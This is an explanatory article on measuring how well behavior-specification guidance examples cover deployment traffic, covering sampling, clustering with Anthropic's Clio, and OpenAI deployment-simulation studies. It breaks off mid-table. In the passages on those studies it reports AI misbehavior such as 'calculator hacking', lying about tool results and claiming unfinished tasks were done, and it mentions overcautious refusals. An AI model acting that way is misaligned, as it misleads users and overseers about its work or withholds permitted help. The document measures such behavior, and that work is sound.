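# Measuring how well a set of guidance examples covers real deployment traffic

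## What it means for examples to cover traffic

A behavior specification is a document in which an AI developer sets out how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Developers often illustrate these documents with guidance examples, which are worked cases that show how a principle applies to a particular request. Deployment traffic is the conversations and tasks that users bring to the model after its release. Measuring coverage means finding out how much of that traffic the examples address.

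OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a typical guidance example, which consists of one request, two replies and a verdict on each. Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the assistant never to refuse a request unless the chain of command, the document's ranking of whose instructions take priority, requires it. In the example that follows, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The reply labeled compliant mentions the industry's heavy regulation and goes straight on to a structured plan, while the reply labeled a violation opens with ethical questions for the founder to consider.

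Suppose other users ask for a business plan for a casino, a cover letter for a job at a cigarette factory, and a school essay on smoking bans. Whether the tobacco example covers these requests depends on what "cover" means, and people who work on specifications use the word for several different things.

### Three meanings of coverage

Clause coverage is the share of a specification's rules that have at least one example or test. Anyone can compute it without seeing user conversations, by checking each rule for a matching example or test. OpenAI built its public test suite around clause coverage. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses, with scores that don't account for how often each situation comes up. A specification could reach 100 percent clause coverage even if most of its examples concern things that users rarely ask about.

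Traffic coverage is the share of deployment traffic that matches at least one guidance example. A conversation matches an example if the two share a category or lie within a set distance of each other. If the category is "business planning", the casino plan matches the tobacco example but the school essay does not. The essay would match if the category were "tobacco".

A developer presumably most wants to know whether the guidance determines what the model should do, and neither figure measures that. A conversation is settled when the guidance as a whole determines what the model should do, so that careful readers agree on the answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) applies much the same standard to its own rules. A good rule lets one reader take a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule, with some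 allowance for judgment calls at the margins. Detailed guidance does not guarantee such agreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three language models used the full Model Spec to judge replies to deliberately difficult requests, and any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

### Distance between texts

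Matching by category needs only a list of categories, while matching by distance needs a way to measure how far apart two texts are. This is usually done with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar content.

If each list had only two entries, each text would be a point on graph paper. A question about a flat bicycle tire might land at (1, 1), one about a slipping bicycle chain at (2, 1), and a request for a sonnet at (9, 8). The two bicycle questions would then be 1 unit apart, and the sonnet request would be about 10 units from both. Real embeddings work the same way but have far more coordinates. A cluster is a group of conversations whose points lie close together. Thousands of bicycle repair questions would form one cluster, and requests for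 sonnets would form another some distance away. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built at Apple, that draws this kind of picture for people who write rules for models. Each dot represents a request and the model's reply, and similar pairs lie near each other.

Someone still has to choose the distance within which a conversation counts as matched. The tobacco example would match every conversation if the limit were loose enough, and only other tobacco business plans if it were strict enough. A traffic coverage figure therefore means little unless its author also states the limit or the list of categories.

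### Weighting by frequency and by cost

A plain count of situations treats a request that arrives once a year like one that arrives every second. Traffic coverage weights each situation by how often it occurs. Write x for a situation and P(x) for its share of traffic, which is also the probability that a conversation picked at random is of that kind. Then

traffic coverage = Σₓ P(x) · 1[x is matched]

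The bracketed term equals 1 if x is matched and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the combined share of the matched situations. Nobody knows P(x) exactly for a live service, but a random sample gives an estimate of the sum. For a hypothetical assistant with 40 guidance examples and a sample of 10,000 conversations, one per user, the estimate is the number of matched conversations divided by 10,000.

Measuring coverage requires deciding what counts as one situation. Two users who want the same tobacco plan for different countries are in the same situation only if the country doesn't change the right answer. Lam and colleagues compare the problem to mapmaking. A world map that showed every centimeter would be immediately out of date and too detailed to navigate with. They think the same is true of any attempt to chart every possible model behavior, because the space of inputs and outputs is unbounded.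 The mapmaker therefore has to decide which differences to keep.

Frequency is also a poor guide to stakes. A clumsy edit to a birthday message costs little, and a wrong answer about a drug dose may cost a great deal. If c(x) stands for the cost of an error in situation x, the weighted version is

cost-weighted coverage = Σₓ P(x) · c(x) · 1[x is matched] ÷ Σₓ P(x) · c(x)

The sum in the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Consider a toy service that handles only three situations: text editing (90 percent of traffic), questions about drug doses (9 percent) and messages from people in crisis (1 percent). Its guidance examples match the last two but not editing, so plain traffic coverage is 10 percent. If an error has a cost of 1 in editing, 10 in dosing and 100 in a crisis, the products of share and cost are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and cost-weighted coverage is 1.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 68 percent.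 With a crisis cost of 1,000, it rises to about 92 percent.

Weighting situations by how serious an error would be has moved the figure from 10 to 92, with the same examples and the same traffic. Those weights can't be derived from the traffic, so somebody has to choose them and defend the choice. The formula also leaves out how likely an error is, so a situation the model already handles well counts as much as one it often gets wrong, if errors in both would be equally serious.

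### Where matched and settled come apart

Traffic coverage counts a conversation as a miss when no guidance example is close to it, even if general rules already settle what the assistant should do. Suppose a user pastes in a knitting pattern and asks to have the inches converted to centimeters, and no example is close to knitting. Under OpenAI's general rules, the assistant follows a user's instructions unless something with higher authority overrides them, and it does not refuse without a reason from the chain of command. Two careful readers would therefore agree that the assistant should convert the measurements.

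A conversation can also match an example closely and still leave the right response open. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wants the assistant to answer, although it also wants the assistant to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting, and it concedes that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's answer. Now suppose a user who mentions no shop asks which shoplifting methods staff most often fail to notice. This request is so close to the example in wording and subject that any sensible similarity threshold would count it as matched. One reader would answer it, citing OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Another would object that a list of what staff fail to notice is a list of tips for getting away with shoplifting.

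Legal philosophers have long worried about this gap. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, retells an illustration from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat on entering a church, to teach his son by example. The boy sees what his father did but cannot tell which features to copy, such as the bare head or the hand his father used. The reader of an example has to work out how it generalizes. Caputo also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that everything resembles everything else in endless ways, so anyone who reasons from cases needs a theory of which similarities count. An embedding distance contains no such theory. It reflects the fact that two requests both concern shoplifting, but gives no special weight to the one fact that determines the answer.

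General rules can also leave it unclear which cases they cover. On Hart's account, as Caputo presents it, a rule has a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, and the contested cases come from the fringe. For example, a rule that sends users with a "medical question" to a doctor clearly applies to someone who describes a rash and wants a diagnosis, but it is unclear whether it applies to a student who asks how vaccines work. Lam and colleagues use a similar rule to argue that the outcome then depends on the model's interpretation, which may differ from what the rule's author intended.

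A nearby case can even push a decision the wrong way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models on requests governed by written rules, and showed them similar past cases. When those cases had no recorded outcome, the models approved less often after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing ones that called for denial. OpenAI's format at least partly guards against this, because its examples usually show a good and a bad reply and label both.

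### What the authors want from their examples

OpenAI describes its guidance examples as short exchanges, often built on a hard prompt near an important decision boundary, where a small change in the request would change the right answer. They are not meant to simulate full, realistic conversations. Their writers remove side issues to make the central conflict and its resolution clear, and secondarily aim to show the tone OpenAI likes. The company keeps the number of examples small and leaves more of the long tail, the many situations that are individually rare, to its evaluations. It compares this arrangement to a constitution and case law, because the written text cannot foresee every case and a working system also needs rulings. In the Model Spec itself, OpenAI says that its specific instructions also serve as a template for handling conflicts whose relative weights would be hard to put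 into words.

This policy complicates measurement. If the examples address the cases that are hardest to answer, the conversations nearest to them will often be hard too, and many of the distant ones will be routine, such as requests for knitting patterns. The right response could easily be clearer in an unmatched conversation than in a matched one, so the unmatched share of traffic is not a reliable measure of the share for which the model has no guidance.

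When Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that specific rules make behavior more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations their writers did not anticipate. It therefore keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviors and otherwise prefers broad principles with the reasons explained. It may add more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests or tool integrations, and these often reflect detailed knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. In its published account, Anthropic justifies these guidelines by what the model does not know and does not mention how many users ask about the topic.

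Case repositories come closest to being designed for breadth. A case repository is a collection of judged cases that a model can consult as precedents when it meets a new one. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described how to build one and tried the early steps on legal advice. They gathered 33 seed questions, many of them from a Reddit forum, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts named the facts that would change what sort of reply they considered appropriate. GPT-4 then wrote variations on each seed question by changing those facts. In the proposed last step, crowd workers rate possible replies and repair badly written cases.

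One seed question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs advertisements. The experts wanted to know, among other things, what data the advertisers collect, so the model produced one version in which they collect none, a second in which they collect it independently, and a third in which they collect it and share it with the company. The three texts are almost the same, and most embeddings would put them close together, yet they differ on a fact that the lawyers thought could change the reply. The method generates variations of each seed, deliberately including some that nobody has seen a user ask. Feng and colleagues want better coverage of the possible cases in a domain, and don't try to reproduce how often real people bring each one.

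None of these sources recommends a set of examples that mirrors traffic, and there is good reason to agree. If examples were drawn in proportion to use, most would cover requests whose answer nobody doubts. The tobacco company example belongs in the set because an overcautious model might lecture the founder, even if people rarely want to start one.

### Why compare them at all

Comparing the examples with traffic is still useful because the people who write specifications cannot foresee every situation that arises in use. OpenAI says that real usage contains contexts and edge cases that only show up at scale. A policy team can carefully place examples along every boundary it has thought of and still miss one that a new group of users crosses daily. If nobody looks for these gaps systematically, they are found by accident. Lam and colleagues observe that when teams leave coverage implicit,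 they tend to repair problems one bug report at a time. Bug reports come only from users who notice a fault and choose to report it, so they are an unrepresentative sample of everyone the fault affects.

In February 2025, OpenAI also planned to extend the set of challenge prompts it uses for testing, especially with cases it had uncovered through real-world use. The guidance changes too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October revision added examples about users who express distress or ungrounded beliefs. A coverage figure therefore applies only to one version of the document and one period of traffic.

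The comparison shows a developer where to start reading. Nobody can go through millions of conversations and check whether the specification settles each one, but a developer can look into a cluster that is far from every example, carries real traffic and seems to involve requests where mistakes would be serious. The cluster may turn out to be about a topic that needs no new guidance, such as knitting patterns, and checking it will have taken only an afternoon. But if two colleagues with the whole specification in front of them write different replies to the same request, that suggests the specification doesn't settle it, which the developer could not have learned from the unmatched share alone.

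## Choosing a sample of traffic to compare with

Before comparing guidance examples with traffic, a developer has to decide what counts as one item, which products and users to include, which dates to draw from, and how many items to draw. Any of these decisions can change the coverage figure even if the examples stay the same, so the figure applies only to the kind of traffic sampled.

### Messages, conversations, users and tasks

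Among 100 users of the invented assistant with 40 guidance examples, 99 each hold one four-message conversation about cooking, a topic none of the examples comes close to. The other user is writing a fantasy novel and holds 99 conversations of 16 messages each, all of which match an example about fiction. Coverage is 1 percent if the developer counts users, 50 percent (99 of 198) if it counts conversations, and 80 percent (1,584 of 1,980) if it counts messages.

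Real traffic can be almost this lopsided. *WildChat* (2024) presents a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models on a free website, after agreeing to share them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34 percent of WildChat's English conversations involved a request for fiction. The share fell to 7.1 percent with only one conversation kept per user. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. One user had more than 30 conversations about the same news editor travelling back to the 1990s.

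Whether to count conversations or users depends on what the developer wants to know. Counting conversations shows how often the model faces a situation, which matters if every reply could do harm. Counting users shows how many people a gap in the guidance affects. The invented assistant's sample has one conversation per user, picked at random from all of that user's conversations, so no heavy user can dominate it. But someone who talks to the assistant every night about the same crisis also counts only once. If possible, a developer should probably compute the figure both ways and look into any large difference.

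Limiting heavy users requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95 percent of users in a later, larger release of WildChat held a single conversation. But researchers can identify those users only by scrambled internet addresses. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) set aside 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had implausibly many conversations. Those addresses produced 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data.

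Long conversations can also distort a sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of drawing conversations for Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations without having staff read them. One is to pick replies at random and keep at most one per conversation. If the sample is a small part of the traffic, a conversation with 40 replies is then about 20 times as likely to be included as one with two. The other is to pick conversations directly, which gives each the same chance. Anthropic picked conversations directly for its general picture of how people use Claude.ai, its chat service, and sampled replies when it compared languages.

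Even with a fixed set of users, counting users rather than messages changes which topics look important. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organizations. They measured each task both by the share of active users who did it in a given week and by its share of messages. Many workers did legal, financial and tax tasks, but those tasks accounted for comparatively few messages. An example about contract law would therefore look more useful if we counted users than if we counted messages.

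Sampling is harder for agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A single agent task can depend on hundreds of tool calls, as OpenAI notes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Counting every step as one item can let a single bug fix outweigh hundreds of ordinary questions, but if the whole task is one item, a decision within it, such as whether to delete a file, isn't measured separately. It seems best to count tasks for the main coverage figure and to draw a separate sample of steps that would be hard to undo.

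Developers face a similar decision about automated requests. Hicke and Tomlinson traced sudden jumps in the later WildChat data to huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. A program that sends the same template 50,000 times gives the model roughly one situation, so a developer may want to count those requests as one.

### Products and users outside the sample

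Most published studies of traffic leave out large parts of it. The usage results in *Clio* (Tamkin et al.) cover the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They exclude business customers, accounts whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain data, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model.

Consumers and organizations use ChatGPT for different tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of consumer use by July 2025. On ChatGPT Enterprise, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing in a given week. Guidance examples about family arguments and homework might therefore cover much of the consumer traffic but very little of the Enterprise traffic. The volume of text the models wrote for Enterprise customers also rose about sevenfold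 between June 2025 and March 2026, so excluding Enterprise traffic from the sample can matter little one year and a lot the next.

Work also moves between products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that coding tasks were continuing to shift from Claude.ai to automated workflows on the API. A developer who sampled only Claude.ai would see coding become rarer and might conclude that examples about code had become less important, even though the coding had only moved to the API.

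The excluded conversations are unlikely to resemble the rest. Someone who turns on a private mode, or refuses to let a company use their data, may well have done so because the subject is sensitive. If nothing is known about the excluded part, its coverage could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Write e for the excluded share of traffic and c for coverage in the part that the developer sampled. Then

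(1 − e) · c ≤ coverage of all traffic ≤ (1 − e) · c + e

Suppose half of the invented assistant's 10,000 sampled conversations match an example, and the products they came from carry 70 percent of its traffic. Coverage of all its traffic is then between 35 and 65 percent. Sampling another million conversations from the same products would not narrow that range, but even a small sample from the remaining products would.

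### The time window

Traffic can change within months. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of tasks, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Individual users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from newcomers who used the assistant differently from the start. A developer who kept sampling the same group of users would have missed most of it.

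Changes in traffic can lower coverage even if the examples stay the same. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 24 percent of traffic in November 2025 and 19 percent in February 2026. A set of examples concentrated on those tasks would have lost about a fifth of its coverage in three months.

A short window also reflects whatever was happening at the time, such as school exams, an election or a weekend. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) uses a higher sampling rate that shows patterns of use down to the hour, and separates API traffic from chat and from Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A sample should at least cover whole weeks, since people presumably ask for different things on weekends. A year-long window would average out seasonal changes, but much of its traffic would be out of date.

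### How many conversations to draw

For a random sample of n conversations, of which a share p match an example, the 95 percent margin of error is

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is one half. With 10,000 conversations, it is then about 1 percentage point, and halving it would take 40,000. For the invented assistant, a larger sample would be a poor use of money, because the earlier range of 35 to 65 percent came entirely from excluded products.

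A better reason to draw more conversations is to measure small groups more precisely. If 1 percent of the assistant's users write in Portuguese, the sample contains about 100 of their conversations, and the margin of error for that group is roughly 10 points. The developer can draw 2,500 Portuguese conversations instead, which cuts the margin to about 2 points. When computing the overall figure, the developer then weights those conversations down to 1 percent.

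The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, and two conversations with the same person usually are not. If each user contributes m conversations, and r is the correlation between whether one of a user's conversations matches and whether another does, the sample is worth only

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent conversations. Ten conversations from each of 1,000 users, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 1,800, and the margin grows from 1 point to 2.3. This is a second argument for taking one conversation per user. No sample of 10,000 is large enough to say much about situations that arise once in 100,000 conversations.

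### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from a study of model behavior that did not examine guidance examples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. Their forecasts depended on whether a sample of past conversations resembled later traffic. A coverage figure that a developer plans to act on depends on the same resemblance.

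Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model. The researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and kept each message along with everything before it. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned. After the new model's release, the team ran the same checks on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior. A coverage study could also sample messages together with the conversation before them, because a message such as "make it shorter" is hard to interpret alone.

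Williams and colleagues' main experiments used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 came from each of three earlier models. All were from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. The team acknowledges that its rates mainly represent this filtered traffic. The same filter would seriously weaken a coverage study, because someone who uploads a lease and asks whether to sign it, or gives an agent access to a company's code, raises questions that seldom come up in plain chat.

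Most forecasts within that slice were close. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7.

The researchers also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are the closest thing in the study to guidance examples, which specification writers also tend to pick for their difficulty. The comparison covered kinds of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and the hard prompts got it right in 7 (54 percent). Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model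 gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change, although the real rate had changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18.

Thirteen cases are not many, and counting smaller changes as well narrows the gap to 20 against 16 out of 27. The result still supports the suspicion that prompts chosen for difficulty are a poor guide to what happens in ordinary use.

The researchers also compared the simulation with a much cruder method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had stayed roughly the same.

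The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better estimate.

A forecast like this can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay differs from the real product, for instance if a tool responds differently. Williams and colleagues ran extra replays to separate these causes. First, they had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real traffic and compared the results with its original behavior there. The requests came from the same traffic, so the difference reflected the replay. Then they compared GPT-5.4's replayed behavior on those openings with its replayed behavior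 on openings from the time of GPT-5.2. The model and replay method were the same, so the difference reflected the change in traffic.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for coverage studies, which have no replay error because they generate no replies. But the 2.5 figure does not apply to them directly, because it describes rates of rare misbehavior across two models released about three months apart. The share of traffic near a set of examples could change by more or less than that.

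The study also gives some evidence for using recent traffic. The team drew openings from long periods, hoping for more variety and some protection against seasonal swings. When it later compared individual weeks, it found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. The switch of model mattered more only for the behaviors that changed most. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts, but they were cautious because OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. For coverage, a reasonable compromise is to take the main sample from the last few weeks and a smaller one from the past year, to catch seasonal topics such as tax returns.

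### When only public conversations are available

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot sample deployment traffic. They can compare OpenAI's published examples with public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but this only measures how well the examples cover conversations from people who used the websites where that data was collected.

Visitors to the LMSYS site mostly came to evaluate models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes their conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and treats WildChat as closer to users' real needs. LMSYS-Chat-1M also has no timestamps or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) points out, so nobody can select conversations by date or limit how many come from heavy users.

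Tamkin and colleagues compared WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with Claude.ai traffic and found that coding was common in all three, but the other main uses differed. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models can do and will agree to do, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. On Claude.ai, the other leading uses were writing, research and education. Measuring coverage on LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore greatly overstate the share of Claude.ai traffic covered by examples about refusing abusive requests.

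Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar gap between WildChat and Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations on WildChat and 3.5 percent on Copilot, while travel made up 0.6 percent on WildChat and 3.2 percent on Copilot. WildChat conversations as a whole looked most like those of Copilot's heaviest users, and they warn against treating WildChat as typical.

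One advantage of public data is that anyone can read the conversations. Gupta and colleagues complain that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic never mention erotic content, though they acknowledge that the companies may have included it in a broader category. They classified about 10 percent of WildChat's English conversations as sexually explicit. An outsider who relied on the companies' published categories might not think to check whether any guidance example covers such requests.

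OpenAI has tested how well WildChat can stand in for its own traffic, again by measuring model behavior and not guidance examples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in deployment traffic. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. However, the errors varied widely, and a range that covers 95 percent of the predictions must
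 allow for errors of up to a factor of about 11. In a narrower comparison on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found average errors of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic.

Six kinds of misbehavior in the test seemed most connected with agent work, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. Users of agents may therefore need a guidance example about long agent tasks even if it matches nothing in WildChat.

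People can also donate their own chat histories. The dataset behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* consists of ChatGPT histories obtained under the European Union's data protection law. Such histories show a person's use over time, which makes it easy to limit heavy users' share of the sample, but they come only from people willing to share them.

Sheahan and Carroll would like AI companies to check public datasets against private traffic and publish the results. A company could do this for coverage too, by matching the same examples against WildChat and its own recent traffic and publishing both percentages. Outsiders would then know roughly how far coverage measured on WildChat is from coverage of the company's traffic, and the company would not have to release any conversations.

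## Grouping private conversations into a picture of usage

The invented assistant's developer now has 10,000 sampled conversations to compare with 40 guidance examples. The developer has to find out what the conversations are about, but they include details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels with employers, and few users expect staff to read them. Reading them all would also take a person 500 hours at three minutes each. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and report only on groups of them.

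The best documented system for grouping private conversations is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024. The parts of its design that most affect a coverage study are the question a model answers about each conversation, which determines how conversations are grouped, and the privacy rules, which remove the smallest groups.

### From a quiz question to a cluster

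Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with public conversations from WildChat. In one, the user pasted in a quiz question, marked "(1 Point)" at the end, about which grievance the American colonists did not have against England.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program can work out some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer must be in English and at most two sentences long, without names, places or any other proper nouns. For the quiz conversation, the model wrote that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about historical events involving the colonies and England. This summary includes "England" despite the ban on proper nouns, and it leaves out the "(1 Point)", which was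 the only sign that someone might be grading the answer.

An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation, two requests for the same thing get similar embeddings even if the users write very differently, and details missing from the summaries can't affect the distance between them.

Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, a simple and widely used algorithm that divides points into k clusters. The analyst chooses k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centers. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. No round can increase the total

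Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, cᵢ is the center of its cluster, and the double bars stand for the distance between them.

Suppose each embedding were a single number, and six conversations lay at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11. With k = 2 and starting centers at 1 and 2, the first center gets only the conversation at 1. The second gets the other five and moves to their average, 7. The conversations at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first center, so they switch to it. The centers then move to 2 and 10, and another round changes nothing.

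If we add a conversation at 5 that resembles none of the others, it joins the cluster around 2, because it is 3 away from that center and 5 away from the other. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a rare situation can easily end up in a common cluster whose title describes something else.

Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form more of a continuum than separate groups, but that k-means still finds useful neighborhoods. They adjust k to the sample size and keep the exact values secret, because these would show how much coordinated abuse could go on before it formed its own cluster.

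A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) then reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from the nearest conversations outside it. It writes a description and a short title that fit the first set but not the second. The quiz question's cluster got the title "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics".

Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It proposes broader titles for groups of similar clusters, removes duplicate titles, assigns each cluster to the title that fits best, and rewrites each title to match the clusters under it. The history quizzes went under a category for multiple-choice questions on various subjects, which went under one for academic writing, research and educational content. Coverage depends a good deal on the level used, because a guidance example about editing an essay would share a category with the history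 quizzes at the top of the hierarchy but not at the bottom.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 to extract the facet. At that rate, the invented assistant's sample would cost about $5, and extracting a second facet from every conversation would cost nearly as much again.

### How well the grouping works

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on conversations whose subjects they already knew. They chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide each into narrower ones and write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations without access to the subjects, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This placed 94 percent of the conversations under the correct subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92 percent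 in every language.

Accuracy was 84 percent on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 worrying subjects such as making illegal drugs. Some of those subjects overlapped. The researchers also suspect that Claude was evasive about such material, both when it wrote the conversations and when it sorted them.

The conversations in these tests are easier to group than real traffic. Each subject had around 1,000 conversations, so no subject was rare, and Claude wrote each conversation with one subject in mind. A subject like financial planning is also far broader than the distinctions in guidance examples.

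Tamkin and colleagues also had people check Clio's output on real conversations. The reviewers judged 96 percent of 200 summaries accurate. Half of the summaries covered ordinary traffic, and the reviewers judged 93 percent of those accurate. The other half covered conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

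In long conversations about several topics, the model sometimes left out some of the requests, and it tended to keep the more harmful ones. This was the most common fault in the summaries, and it is more worrying for coverage than the misplaced 3 percent. If a user spends 20 messages on a spreadsheet and then mentions having stopped taking their heart medication, the summary might well mention only the spreadsheet, because the remark about medication isn't harmful in the sense of breaking a rule.

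Each summary goes into only one cluster, even if it covers every topic in the conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations spanned several topics as of May 2026. At that rate, about 1,000 conversations in the invented assistant's sample would have at least one topic missing from the count. One remedy is to have a model split each conversation into separate requests before extracting any facets.

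Cluster sizes also depend partly on chance. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains.

### What Anthropic's usage reports do now

Anthropic's reports have moved toward that combination. For the first report in its Economic Index, a series on AI and work, Anthropic ran Clio on about a million conversations from a single week and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) added comparisons between regions and a study of how businesses use the API. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures based on Claude's answers to fixed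 questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded.

By June 2026, Anthropic was publishing clusters of requests alongside the results of fixed classifiers. One classifier sorts the main product of a conversation into more than 30 types, such as explanations, emails and recipes. Another rates from 1 to 5 how much the user leaves for Claude to decide. Anthropic also studies its agents this way. One analysis covered about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

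Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with it (Anthropic, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the grouped results.

These reports are about work and society and were not meant to find gaps in guidance, but Anthropic has used Clio's clusters for something similar. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's staff as saying they made Claude less inclined to refuse requests by looking at the topics people brought, then hiring people to write training data on those topics and generating more with models. They did not use the conversations themselves. A developer could write guidance examples the same way, starting from a cluster's title and inventing the details.

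### Why the facet question decides what is similar

The embedding model receives only the answer to the facet question, so that question determines which conversations end up close together. For example, Tamkin and colleagues note that asking about the topic arranges conversations differently from asking about the user's prompting style. For their study of Claude.ai, they asked what task the user wanted done.

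That suits a study of the economy, but many guidance examples are about a decision, such as whether to help or how far to believe the user. A developer could therefore also ask what the assistant has to decide in each conversation, apart from how to do the task well. The table shows the answers to both questions for the quiz conversation from WildChat and two invented ones.

| Conversation | Task requested | Judgment the assistant has to make |
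|---|---|---|
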